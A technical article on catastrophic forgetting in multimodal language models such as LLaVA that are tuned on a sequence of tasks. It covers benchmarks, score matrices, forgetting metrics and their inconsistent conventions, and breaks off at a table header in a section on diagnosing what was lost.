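# Catastrophic forgetting in multimodal language models tuned on a sequence of tasks: measurement, weight and output penalties, and gradient projection

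## How a vision-language model is tuned on one task after another, and why it forgets

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a neural network abruptly loses what it had learned because training on new material changes its weights. It affects multimodal language models, also called vision-language models, which take an image and text and reply in text. A team might tune such a model to read receipts, then to sort product photographs, then to answer questions about charts, and find that it can no longer read receipts.

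### The parts of the model and how it learns

Many experiments on this problem use LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues built by joining two existing models with a small connector (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The image encoder comes from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, and it turns a picture into a grid of feature vectors. The language model, Vicuna, writes the answer. In the first LLaVA, the connector is a single matrix that converts each image feature into a vector of the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes the picture as if it were extra words in the prompt. LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network.

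Liu and colleagues trained the connector alone first, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. They then trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions with good answers, and kept the image encoder frozen throughout. This second step is instruction tuning. Each example is a triple of image, instruction and answer, and training raises the probability that the model gives to the answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

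L = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | image, instruction, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Here aᵢ is the i-th token of the answer. A correct token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.99 adds about 0.01. Only the answer's tokens contribute to the loss, which is conditioned on the image and the instruction, so the model learns what to reply and in what form. The form matters because it differs between datasets. One uses the letter of a multiple-choice option, another a single word, and a third the coordinates of a box around an object.

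Updating every weight of a large language model takes a lot of memory, so most teams tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for text models. For a weight matrix W0 with d rows and k columns, LoRA freezes W0 and trains an update made from two thin matrices:

W = W0 + AB

A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. (Hu and colleagues swap the letters and write BA.) One of them starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Tuning a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

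Freezing W0 does not protect what the model could do before tuning, because every input passes through the sum W0 + AB. When the same pair of matrices, A and B, is used for a series of tasks, training on each new task changes them again. Subtracting AB restores the original model exactly, but it also removes everything learned since.

### A sequence of tasks without the old data

The model is trained on T tasks in order, each with its own dataset of triples. Training on one task is called a stage. Stage t starts from the weights produced by stage t−1 and minimises the loss on task t's data only. The model before the first stage is the base model, and running the stages with no protection for old skills is called sequential fine-tuning. After each stage, researchers test the model on the tasks seen so far, which gives a table of scores.

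The obvious remedy is joint training, which pools the data of all tasks and trains on everything at once. In their survey *Continual Learning for Generative AI*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) name storage cost and data privacy as the usual obstacles. A hospital, for example, may lend scans for one project on condition that the developer deletes them afterwards. Often the team never had the old data, because most developers who publish a model's weights do not publish its training data. Joint training also takes more computation. With ten tasks of equal size, a team that retrains on the whole pool whenever a task arrives processes 55 datasets' worth of examples, against ten for sequential fine-tuning.

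Joint training is the usual reference for the best attainable score, though a sequentially tuned model can exceed it on a single task. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA both ways on the eight tasks of their *CoIN* benchmark. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the jointly trained model scored 57%, while the sequentially tuned model scored 82% straight after the ScienceQA stage. They attribute the gap to the differing instructions of the other seven datasets, which a model tuned on a single dataset does not have to handle. After all eight stages, the sequential model's score had dropped to 21%.

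### Two weights and two tasks

A model with two weights can show why this happens. It takes inputs x1 and x2, outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2, and starts at w = (1, 1).

Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 2. The starting weights give 1 + 1 = 2, so the model already solves A. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target 0, but the starting weights give 1. The model then trains on B alone, by gradient descent on the squared error. B's output is w1, so the error is w1² and the gradient is (2·w1, 0). The second component is zero because B's second input is zero, so w2 stays at 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 falls from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64 and on towards 0. A's output, w1 + w2, therefore falls from 2 to 1.8 to 1.64 and on towards 1.

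| Weights | Output on A (target 2) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Start: (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| After training on B alone: (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| A solution to both: (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

The weights in the last row, (0, 2), solve both tasks, so A and B do not conflict. Training on B missed that solution because nothing in B's data pushes w2 up. Joint training would have found it, since (0, 2) is the only point where both errors are zero. Forgetting can therefore happen even when the old and new tasks are compatible, because the new task can have many solutions and training may stop at one that does not solve the old task.

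*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) builds its analysis on the general version of this result, from earlier work. When a linear model has more weights than a task determines, gradient descent run to convergence ends at the solution of the new task closest to where it started. In the example, every point with w1 = 0 solves B. The nearest to (1, 1) is (0, 1), at a distance of 1, whereas (0, 2) is about 1.41 away. Gradient descent therefore ends at (0, 1), which no longer solves task A even though it is the solution of B closest to the old weights.

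How much a task is forgotten depends on how its inputs overlap with the new ones. Training on B can only shift the weights along B's input, which changes A's output in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs, here 1. If B's input had been (1, −1), the dot product would have been zero and A's output would have stayed at 2 whatever B's target. Nearly identical inputs also cause little forgetting, as long as some set of weights solves both tasks. Evron and colleagues found that after a single pass through two tasks, forgetting is worst at intermediate angles, such as the 45 degrees between (1, 1) and (1, 0).

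Going back to old data repairs the damage. Training on A again moves the weights from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), and training on B then moves them to (0, 1.5), where A's output is 1.5. Another round of each brings A's output to 1.75, and every further round halves the remaining error. Evron and colleagues proved that cycling through tasks with a common solution drives forgetting to zero in the limit, although tasks can be chosen so that the model forgets almost everything in a single pass. Their theorems concern linear models and apply to deep networks only when those networks are almost linear in their weights, as very wide ones can be. For LLaVA, the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect will be.

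### Stability, plasticity and the families of defence

Researchers describe the difficulty as balancing stability, the ability to keep old skills, against plasticity, the ability to learn new ones. A model with frozen weights is perfectly stable but learns nothing. Sequential fine-tuning is near the opposite extreme, with high plasticity and low stability.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, argue that a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones if the training objective contains some signal from the old data and the model has spare capacity. They trained a language model of 2 million weights on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. When they mixed in examples of the old tasks that the model itself had generated before each stage, forgetting disappeared.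 Limited capacity was harder to overcome. A model of 6 million weights that had already trained on 100 billion tokens of text could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. The two-weight model has the same limit, since no pair of weights solves all three tasks if we add a third with input (0, 1) and target 0.

The defences fall into five families.

- A weight penalty adds a cost to the loss for moving weights that mattered to old tasks.
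- An output penalty adds a cost when the model's output probabilities drift away from those of its own earlier version.
- Projection strips from each update the part that would change a layer's response to old inputs.
- Replay keeps some old examples and mixes them into later training.
- Separate modules give each task its own small set of weights, often a LoRA pair, and then need a way to pick the right set for each input.

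Replay is the most direct of these, since it restores the information that the new task's loss lacks. But it faces the same storage and privacy constraints that ruled out joint training, though on a smaller scale. Much research therefore focuses on replay-free methods, which keep no old examples. Text models can avoid storing old examples by generating their own. This only partly works for a LLaVA-type model, which can generate text but not the images that its old questions were about.

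### From addition sums to image questions

The problem is older than language models. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, credits its discovery to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and to Ratcliff soon after. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the sums that involve a two. Its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. In a comparable experiment, people who learned a second set of word pairs after a first forgot the first set gradually.

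French attributes forgetting to the same feature that makes neural networks useful, which is that one set of weights stores everything. What the network learns from one example therefore affects how it handles others, and this can damage what it learned before. Most early remedies tried to reduce the overlap between the internal patterns that old and new inputs produce, often by letting only a few units respond to each input. This reduced forgetting somewhat, but the networks generalised less well. Prior training seemed more promising. McRae and Hetherington found that in highly regular domains, first training the network on a random sample of the domain eliminated the interference.

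That reasoning suggests a heavily pretrained model should be fairly safe from forgetting, but deep networks in general have not been. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes them as almost completely lacking the human ability to learn continually. Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) introduced the first dedicated test of forgetting in multimodal models, EMT (Evaluating MulTimodality), in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*.

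EMT treats the model as an image classifier. The tester shows it a picture from a standard dataset, asks what the object or number is, and lists the permitted labels. The model replies in free text, so a second language model, GPT-3.5, checks whether each reply matches the correct label. Accuracy is the share of replies that GPT-3.5 marks as correct. Zhai and colleagues used four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and miniImagenet (100 classes).

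Zhai and colleagues first compared four published multimodal models with their own image encoders. On miniImagenet, LLaVA's encoder alone reached 79% classification accuracy, while the 7-billion-weight LLaVA reached 14%. They call this gap catastrophic forgetting, which seems too strong. LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen, so it lost nothing, and the language model may never have learned to name those classes on request.

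Their tuning experiments are better evidence, because they compare one model before and after. Three passes of LoRA tuning on CIFAR-10 had these effects on LLaVA:

| Dataset | Before | After tuning on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.7% | 94.6% |
| MNIST | 57.0% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 3.1% |
| miniImagenet | 14.1% | 17.9% |

The 94.6% is somewhat inflated because the test pictures came from the training data, but this does not affect the collapse on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Tuning only the connector did less damage and at first even improved some results. One pass on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy to 47% on CIFAR-100 and 35% on miniImagenet, although accuracy on MNIST fell to 20%. By the third pass, accuracy on CIFAR-100 had fallen back to 36%. Zhai and colleagues think the early gains came from a better match between image features and words, which further training then worsened through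 overfitting.

After tuning, LLaVA's wrong answers often came from the list of labels it had just learned, even when it still recognised roughly what was in the picture. Tuned on MNIST, it replied to a photograph of an airplane with "The airplane is 8." Tuned on CIFAR-10, it called 95% of the French bulldogs in miniImagenet dogs. Measured forgetting also depends on the scoring rule. With a GPT-3.5 judge, the MNIST-tuned model scored 7% on CIFAR-10 and the base model 57%. When Zhai and colleagues instead matched each reply to the closest permitted label, the scores were 62% and 68%. The same change raised the CIFAR-10-tuned model's score on CIFAR-100 only from 3% to 6%. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) later reported a pattern consistent with the airplane reply, in which much of the forgetting in such models goes with a drift in which tokens they tend to output.

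Each EMT run had a single tuning stage, and all its tasks were classification. Chen and colleagues noted the limit to classification when they built CoIN, whose eight tasks also include reading text in images, answering questions from blind users and locating objects.

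## Choosing the task sequence and scoring the model after each stage

How much a model seems to forget depends on the tasks it learns, their order and how its answers are scored. A company that adapts a model to its own products cannot choose the tasks and can at most change their order. Researchers evaluating defences against forgetting usually use a published sequence so that they can compare their results with other people's.

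### Four published sequences

CoIN starts with ScienceQA. The later stages cover reading text in photographs (TextVQA), naming objects (ImageNet), reasoning about scenes (GQA), answering questions from blind people (VizWiz), locating objects (three datasets of the RefCOCO family), answering general questions (VQAv2) and reading printed text (OCR-VQA). Chen and colleagues picked this order at random. The stages range from 12,000 training examples for ScienceQA to 165,000 for OCR-VQA.

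*HiDe-LLaVA* (2025) proposes both the UCIT benchmark and a defence against forgetting. UCIT's six datasets are ImageNet-R (drawings and other renderings of familiar objects), ArxivQA (figures from scientific papers), captions for VizWiz photographs, IconQA (abstract diagrams), CLEVR-Math (arithmetic about computer-generated scenes) and Flickr30k (captions for ordinary photographs).

In *MLLM-CL*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around five fields of work: remote sensing, medicine, autonomous driving, science and finance. The finance dataset they first considered had Chinese captions, so they used other models to write and check multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about stock charts. *MCITlib* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a code library that runs eight methods under the same settings, includes this sequence under the name MLLM-DCL, along with the UCIT benchmark.

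In *Continual LLaVA*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2024) assembled COAST, which has three task sequences. One moves between domains and another between capabilities such as conversation and detailed description, and both have 20,000 training and 5,000 test examples per task. The third reuses CoIN's datasets. Cao and colleagues ran each sequence in three different orders and averaged the results.

| Sequence | Tasks | Form of the answers |
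|---|---|---|
| CoIN | ScienceQA, TextVQA, ImageNet, GQA, VizWiz, locating objects, VQAv2, OCR-VQA | option letters, box coordinates, otherwise a word or phrase |
| UCIT | ImageNet-R, ArxivQA, VizWiz captions, IconQA, CLEVR-Math, Flickr30k | short answers, option letters, captions |
| MLLM-CL domains | remote sensing, medicine, driving, science, finance | short answers, sentences, option letters, yes or no |
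| COAST domains | charts, documents, icons, medical images | mostly short answers |
| COAST capabilities | conversation, reasoning, locating objects, description | free text, coordinates |

In all of these, the test questions come from the same datasets as the training examples, which is rarely the case for a deployed model. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a second sequence in which training and test data differ. For example, the model learns to read text from one collection and is tested on another (OCRBench). The sequence continues with mathematics and logic, visual perception, and operating graphical interfaces.

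### Data the base model has already seen

A dataset is a poor choice for the sequence if the base model has already trained on it. LLaVA-1.5's instruction tuning used a mixture of about 665,000 examples, which *LLaVA-c* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2025) breaks down by source. The mixture includes 72,140 examples from GQA, roughly the size of CoIN's GQA stage, as well as examples from TextVQA and OCR-VQA. Running CoIN on LLaVA-1.5 therefore partly teaches the model tasks it has already learned.

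The score after such a stage reflects earlier training as well as the stage itself. In Chen and colleagues' results, for example, another model, Qwen-VL, scored 64.10% on VQAv2 before any tuning, 71.00% just after the VQAv2 stage and 67.75% at the end of the sequence. Someone who saw only the last two scores might conclude that the model had remembered the task well, when most of the ability was there before tuning.

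Testing on data the base model already handles well also overstates the benefit of methods that barely change the weights, because they keep a score the base model had before tuning. The two-weight example has this flaw, since the starting weights (1, 1) already solve task A. A model left untrained would show no forgetting on A, and only its failure on B would show that it had learned nothing.

UCIT uses datasets that were absent from LLaVA's pre-training and on which LLaVA scored poorly. Later papers still choose benchmarks for similar reasons. For example, *Progressive Multimodal Alignment for Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses UCIT and the MLLM-CL domains because the base model's weak scores on them suggest a low risk of leakage.

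A low score doesn't prove that the data is new to the model, though, because word-for-word scoring can mark down correct answers for their phrasing. Under that scoring, the LLaVA model that Chen and colleagues started from averaged 7.12% on CoIN's tasks, but a language model that graded the content of the same answers gave them 65 out of 100. Where the developer has published a list of training data, the team should check that list too.

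The check also has to be repeated for every new base model. In *MLLM-CTBench*, a benchmark of seven tasks that call for step-by-step reasoning, Guo, Hou and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5 scored 35.81% on the economics questions before tuning, while the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 78.23%. Tuning on that task alone raised Qwen2.5-VL's score to 91.28%. Qwen2.5-VL therefore has much less to learn from this stage than LLaVA would, and much less to forget.

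### Order, wording and the amount of data

Chen and colleagues varied three features of CoIN and retrained LLaVA each time. They measured forgetting by backward transfer (BWT), the mean change in a task's score from the end of its own stage to the end of the sequence. A negative value indicates forgetting. In the original setting, BWT was −32.62 points.

For the first experiment, Chen and colleagues put the tasks in alphabetical order, from GQA to VQAv2. BWT improved to −25.90, and the average score at the end of the sequence rose from 28.7% to 36.3%. They still judged this order worse overall because the running average, which counts the scores after every stage, fell from 32.97 to 31.08. In alphabetical order, locating objects and ImageNet come second and third. The model scored poorly on both after training on later tasks, which lowered the average at every later stage. The better order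 therefore depends on whether the team will use the model throughout the sequence or only after the last stage.

Order also affects learning itself. ScienceQA scored 82% right after its stage when it came first but 60% when it came fifth.

The second experiment varied the wording of the instructions. Six of CoIN's eight tasks use the same request for a single word or phrase. Giving each task its own wording made almost no difference (BWT −33.67). Drawing the wording for each example at random from ten templates raised the running average to 38.37 and the final ScienceQA score from 21% to 55%, although the VizWiz score fell from 32% to 13%. Chen and colleagues suggest that varied templates teach the model what an instruction means, so that it depends less on particular words. BWT hardly changed, at −31.75, because the model also learned several of the tasks better, so its scores on them had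 further to fall.

For the third experiment they cut the training data for every task by the same proportion:

| Share of the data | Average score just after each stage | Average score at the end | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.1 | 30.9 | −16.17 |
| 40% | 55.4 | 30.6 | −24.85 |
| 60% | 55.8 | 23.2 | −32.57 |
| 80% | 58.9 | 25.2 | −33.60 |
| 100% | 61.4 | 28.7 | −32.62 |

With a tenth of the data, forgetting was half as large and the final average was slightly higher. But BWT improved mostly because the model learned less. The gap in BWT between the first and last rows is about 16 points, and 14 of those come from lower scores just after each stage. The extreme case is locating objects, where the model scored 31% with all the data but under 4% with a tenth of it, which left almost nothing to forget. Still, using ten times as much data for each task did not raise the final average, so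 a team with large datasets should try a smaller sample before training on all the data. Chen and colleagues give one result for each setting, so differences of two or three points could be chance.

Other experiments on task order suggest that the form of the answers matters a good deal. Cao and colleagues tested their own method for reducing forgetting on each COAST sequence in three different orders. The average score stayed between 36.65 and 37.43 on the domain sequence, but ranged from 51.47 to 61.16 on the capability sequence, with the lowest score when locating objects was the final task. With that order, a sequentially tuned model put coordinates into its image descriptions without being asked.

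In MLLM-CTBench, Guo and colleagues ran their seven tasks in forward and reverse order. LLaVA-1.5's final average hardly differed, at 35.60 in one order and 34.36 in the other, but scores on individual tasks changed much more. Its score on art questions fell by 17.02 points in the forward order and 24.37 in reverse. Running the reverse order is an easy check on any sequence, and the results should be reported for each task because the average can stay nearly the same when individual scores change.

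### Runs to compare against

The scores of a model trained with a defense against forgetting should be compared with those of the base model, a separate copy tuned on each task alone, a model trained on all the tasks together, and a model tuned on the tasks in sequence without a defense.

Scoring the base model takes only one round of testing and shows what each stage added, which is sometimes nothing. In Zhao and colleagues' ability sequence, LLaVA-1.5 scored 31.10% on reading text before any training, the same 31.10% after the reading stage, and 10.80% after three more stages of plain LoRA tuning. A measure of forgetting would record a loss of about 20 points, all of it ability that the base model already had.

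Tuning a fresh copy of the model on each task alone shows how well it can learn that task. This comparison is needed because a defence can avoid forgetting by hampering the learning of new tasks, and because earlier stages can make later tasks harder to learn even with no defence. Zhao and colleagues found that models that had already learned the driving tasks did worse on science than models that started fresh, and longer training did not close the gap. The separate copies are not a realistic target, since they require one model per task and someone must know which one to use.

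Joint training gives a fairer target for a single model. In MLLM-CTBench, the separate copies of LLaVA-1.5 averaged 52.30 and the jointly trained model averaged 50.48, while sequential fine-tuning averaged about 35 in either order. The table lists the base model's average as 24.94, but that average counts a missing mathematics score as zero. On Qwen2.5-VL, the jointly trained model scored slightly higher than the separate copies, 69.13 against 68.01.

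A defence against forgetting has to beat plain sequential fine-tuning, and a team should run that baseline itself because published results can differ widely. Zhao and colleagues found that plain LoRA tuning over their five domains ended at an average of 28.49. In MCITlib, Guo and colleagues ran plain LoRA over the same domains in the same order, with the same base model, and got 53.00. The base model's scores agree to the second decimal in both papers, so the difference probably comes from the training settings rather than the tests. A defence that ended at 45 would be about 16.5 points above the first baseline but 8 points below the second.

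### The score matrix

The scores from all the stages form a matrix, in which the entry A(t,i) is the score on task i after stage t. MCITlib includes the complete matrix for plain LoRA tuning of LLaVA-1.5 on UCIT, to which the last column here adds the average of each row:

| After the stage on | ImageNet-R | ArxivQA | VizWiz | IconQA | CLEVR-Math | Flickr30k | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
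| ImageNet-R | 92.00 | | | | | | 92.00 |
| ArxivQA | 90.63 | 91.03 | | | | | 90.83 |
| VizWiz | 74.00 | 91.40 | 61.90 | | | | 75.77 |
| IconQA | 72.73 | 78.53 | 53.03 | 79.87 | | | 71.04 |
| CLEVR-Math | 68.97 | 77.60 | 49.43 | 67.67 | 78.33 | | 68.40 |
| Flickr30k | 58.03 | 77.63 | 44.39 | 67.40 | 61.77 | 58.22 | 61.24 |

Each column tracks the score on one task and often shows which stage lowered it. The ImageNet-R score barely fell after the ArxivQA stage, but it dropped 16.6 points when the model learned to caption VizWiz photographs and another 10.9 at the other captioning stage, Flickr30k. The ArxivQA score held steady until the IconQA stage, when it fell 12.9 points.

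Four summary numbers are in common use. With T for the number of tasks, they are:

MFT = (1/T) Σᵢ A(i,i)

MFN = (1/T) Σᵢ A(T,i)

MAA = (1/T) Σₜ [(1/t) Σᵢ≤ₜ A(t,i)]

BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σᵢ<T [A(T,i) − A(i,i)]

MFT, the just-learned average, is the mean of the diagonal, 461.35 / 6 = 76.89. MFN, the final average, is the mean of the bottom row, 367.44 / 6 = 61.24. MAA, the running average, is the mean of the row averages, (92.00 + 90.83 + 75.77 + 71.04 + 68.40 + 61.24) / 6 = 76.55. MAA gives more weight to earlier tasks, since the first task counts in every row average and the last task in only one.

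BWT needs the change in each task from the diagonal to the bottom row. The base model's scores, also from MCITlib, make it possible to work out how much of each gain survived:

| Task | Base model | Just learned | At the end | Change | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 16.27 | 92.00 | 58.03 | −33.97 | 55% |
| ArxivQA | 53.73 | 91.03 | 77.63 | −13.40 | 64% |
| VizWiz | 38.39 | 61.90 | 44.39 | −17.51 | 26% |
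| IconQA | 19.20 | 79.87 | 67.40 | −12.47 | 79% |
| CLEVR-Math | 20.63 | 78.33 | 61.77 | −16.56 | 71% |
| Flickr30k | 41.88 | 58.22 | 58.22 | 0 | |

The changes add up to −93.91. The last task has had no chance to forget, so MCITlib divides by five and gets −18.78.

The final column is not a standard measure, but it shows a difference in forgetting that the drops in score do not. The model's scores on VizWiz and CLEVR-Math each fell by about 17 points. However, it had gained only 23.5 points on VizWiz from that task's stage and kept 6 of them, whereas it had gained nearly 58 on CLEVR-Math and kept 41. By the end, the model captioned VizWiz photographs only slightly better than it had before the sequence began.

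No single summary number is enough. A method that learns nothing can still get a good BWT. In the same tests, ModalPrompt, which learns prompts instead of updating weights, had an almost perfect BWT of −0.15, but its final average was 52.53, well below plain LoRA's 61.24. Guo and colleagues call this "learn less and forget less". MFN is the most useful figure if people will only use the finished model, and MFT helps explain it. If MFN is low and MFT is high, the model learned the tasks and then forgot them; if both are low, it never learned them well.

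The number of scores in the matrix grows quickly with the number of tasks, and eight tasks need 36. On CoIN's full test sets, which include 107,000 questions for VQAv2, a complete matrix takes about 540,000 generated answers. LLaVA-c (Liu et al.) found that 2,000 test examples per dataset gave nearly the same accuracy as 10,000. At 2,000 questions per task, the eight-task matrix needs 72,000 answers.

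### Forgetting measured from the best earlier score

BWT compares the final score with the score straight after a task's own stage. Cao and colleagues use a different starting point, which is the best score the model ever had on the task before the end:

F = (1/(T−1)) Σᵢ<T [max A(t,i) − A(T,i)], with the maximum over stages t = i to T−1

F is positive when the model forgets, whereas BWT is negative. They have the same magnitude on every UCIT task above except ArxivQA, where the model scored 91.03 right after learning the task and 91.40 one stage later, after training on VizWiz captions. Its final ArxivQA score was 77.63, so F is 13.77 and BWT is −13.40. Averaged over the five tasks, F is 18.86 and BWT is −18.78.

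The gap between backward transfer (BWT) and forgetting measured from the best earlier score can be small, but it can also change whether a task counts as improved or forgotten. In MCITlib's score matrix for DISCO, a method that keeps a separate LoRA update for each task, ArxivQA scores 91.77 after its own stage, 93.97 two stages later and 93.07 at the end. BWT compares the final score with the score after the task's own stage, so it records an improvement of 1.30 points. Measured from the best earlier score, ArxivQA dropped by 0.90 points.

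Both answers are correct. BWT measures whether performance on a task improved or declined over the rest of the sequence, and F measures whether the model has lost performance it once had. F has a statistical weakness, though, because it uses the highest of several noisy scores. On a test of 2,000 questions, the sampling error of a score near 91% is about 0.6 points, so ArxivQA's rise of 0.37 might be luck. If a lucky score becomes the maximum, a later return to normal looks like forgetting. More stages give more chances for this to happen, so small values of F in a long sequence are weak evidence of forgetting.

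### Conventions that change the numbers

Papers use the same abbreviation for different calculations. Chen and colleagues divide the sum of the changes by T, although the last task always contributes zero. *SEFE* (2025), which MCITlib refers readers to for detailed formulas, also divides by T. But MCITlib's printed values can be reproduced only by dividing by T−1. On UCIT, dividing by six instead of five would change −18.78 to −15.65.

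The effect on CoIN is larger. The eight changes in LLaVA's scores add up to −261.00. Dividing by eight gives the published −32.62, while dividing by seven gives −37.29. Comparing CoIN's BWT with MCITlib's without converting would understate CoIN's forgetting by nearly five points.

A published BWT may also differ from what the paper's own formula gives. MLLM-CTBench (Guo et al.) defines BWT with N−1 in the denominator, where N is the number of tasks. The six changes it reports for LLaVA-1.5 in the forward order add up to −107.58. Dividing by six, as the formula requires, gives −17.93, but the published value is −15.37, which is the sum divided by seven.

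If a paper also reports MFT and MFN, readers can check whether its BWT uses T or T − 1 as the divisor. If BWT equals MFN − MFT, the divisor is T. SEFE, for example, reports a BWT of −8.65, which equals 67.29 − 75.94. Multiplying by T/(T − 1) converts a BWT from the T convention to the T − 1 convention, a factor of 1.2 for six tasks and 1.25 for five.

The names of the averages also vary. MLLM-CTBench uses AP for the final average. Zhao and colleagues list an "Average" after each stage, which is the average of that stage's row in the matrix. Others call the last of these MFN.

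How answers are marked matters more than any of this. Chen and colleagues compare replies with the correct answer word for word, with slight variations between tasks, while Cao and colleagues ask GPT-4o to grade each answer for quality, relevance and usefulness. On CoIN's datasets, the two groups' jointly trained models have almost the same average score, 57.18 and 57.03, but the ImageNet score is 95.55 in one paper and 60.93 in the other, and the OCR-VQA score is 55.65 in the first and 79.04 in the second. The training differed too, but such close averages clearly don't mean that the scores are comparable.

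Some results tables already mix scoring methods. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares methods on CoIN with LLaVA-1.5. Its figures for Continual LLaVA match, to the second decimal, Cao and colleagues' GPT-4o-graded scores, averaged over three task orders. In seven of eight columns, its figures for plain fine-tuning match Chen and colleagues' word-for-word scores from the experiment with a different instruction for each task. The table reports 53.33 for Continual LLaVA and 29.06 for fine-tuning, but an unknown part of that gap comes from the change of grader.

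Captions are harder to score because a caption is not simply right or wrong. Testers usually measure its overlap with captions that people wrote, using measures such as CIDEr, and then average the result with accuracies from other tasks. A point of CIDEr is not equivalent to a point of accuracy, so a single captioning task can move the average in ways that have little to do with the other tasks. *SEARS* (November 2026) still reports MFT, MFN, MAA and BWT, but it compares totals only within a benchmark because the scoring conventions differ.

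### Testing abilities outside the sequence

The matrix covers only the tasks the team trained the model on. Users may also want the model to hold a conversation or describe a picture at length, and training on a sequence of narrow tasks can destroy these abilities without changing any entry in the matrix.

Liu and colleagues tested for this in LLaVA-c. They tuned LLaVA-1.5 on IconQA, Super-CLEVR (questions about computer-generated vehicles), CLEVR-Math, FigureQA (questions about charts) and ArxivQA in turn. They then scored the final model on those five tasks and on general tests, including LLaVA Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers a language model grades. One of the methods they tried for reducing forgetting was O-LoRA, which gives each task its own low-rank update and keeps the updates at right angles to one another. O-LoRA averaged 54.0 on the five tuned tasks, against 41.0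 for plain fine-tuning, and beat every other existing method they tried, but its score on LLaVA Bench fell by 60%.

All five training sets ask for an option letter or a very short answer. Liu and colleagues found that models tuned on such instructions overfit to them. After a stage on GQA, for example, a model tuned with Chen and colleagues' method replied with a word or phrase whatever the question. This habit doesn't lower scores on tasks that call for short answers, so the matrix can't show it.

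The choice of general test matters too. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took the 665,000 examples on which LLaVA-1.5 normally trains all at once and split them into six successive stages. Plain sequential tuning scored only slightly lower than joint training on POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture (83.8 against 87.4). The gap was much larger on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test (49.5 against 65.9), and on LLaVA Bench (24.8 against 66.4). Testing on POPE alone would have missed most of this loss. At least one general test should require free-form answers, preferably the kind the model's users will ask for.

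For their own method, which mixes old and new weights after each stage and penalises drift in the model's internal response to unrelated questions, Liu and colleagues published a fuller table than most. It starts with the base model, scores tasks before the model has trained on them, and adds a general test called MME, made up of yes-or-no questions:

| Test | Base model | After IconQA | After Super-CLEVR | After CLEVR-Math | After FigureQA | After ArxivQA |
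|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IconQA | 17.5 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| Super-CLEVR | 17.9 | 32.3 | 49.2 | 47.5 | 45.9 | 46.0 |
| CLEVR-Math | 19.3 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 48.4 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| FigureQA | 17.0 | 17.9 | 18.1 | 18.9 | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| ArxivQA | 52.8 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 90.4 |
| MME | 1509.3 | 1443.0 | 1451.0 | 1420.7 | 1482.9 | 1490.2 |

Testing the model on a task before that task's own stage shows how training on earlier tasks affects its score. Training on IconQA alone raised the Super-CLEVR score from 17.9 to 32.3, so almost half of the total gain came before the Super-CLEVR stage. A reader of the standard matrix would attribute all of the gain to that stage.

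The MME score was down 89 points after the third stage but only 19 at the end. Testing only at the end would have missed the larger loss, which matters if the team releases the model between stages. Plain sequential fine-tuning lowered the score far more. After a shorter sequence of IconQA, Super-CLEVR and ArxivQA, the model scored 712.2 on MME, less than half of the base model's score, although it did well on ArxivQA, with 92.8.

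## Finding out what was lost: answer format, knowledge or use of the image

An entry in the score matrix can fall for several reasons. The model may know the answer but give it in the wrong format, it may ignore the question and give the kind of answer that a recent stage rewarded, or it may have lost the knowledge. A score can also hold steady even though the model now reaches the right answer without using the image. The remedy depends on the cause. For instance, varied training examples can restore the answer format but won't necessarily restore lost knowledge.

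### Scoring the same replies twice

One ScienceQA question in CoIN shows a map and asks for the name of the marked colony, with four lettered options. After the last stage of the sequence, LLaVA correctly replied "New Hampshire", but word-for-word scoring counted the answer as wrong because the expected reply was the option's letter, "B".

To separate such cases from real errors, Chen and colleagues scored every reply in two ways. One is the word-for-word comparison, or exact match, which accepts a box if the area it shares with the reference box is more than half of the area the two cover together. The other score comes from a judge, the language model Qwen1.5-32B, with a prompt to ignore the structure of the reply and grade its key information from 0 to 10. The judge gave "New Hampshire" a 10. The table shows both scores for LLaVA, with the judge's averages on a scale of 100:

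| Task | Exact match, just learned | Exact match, end | Judge, base model | Judge, just learned | Judge, end |
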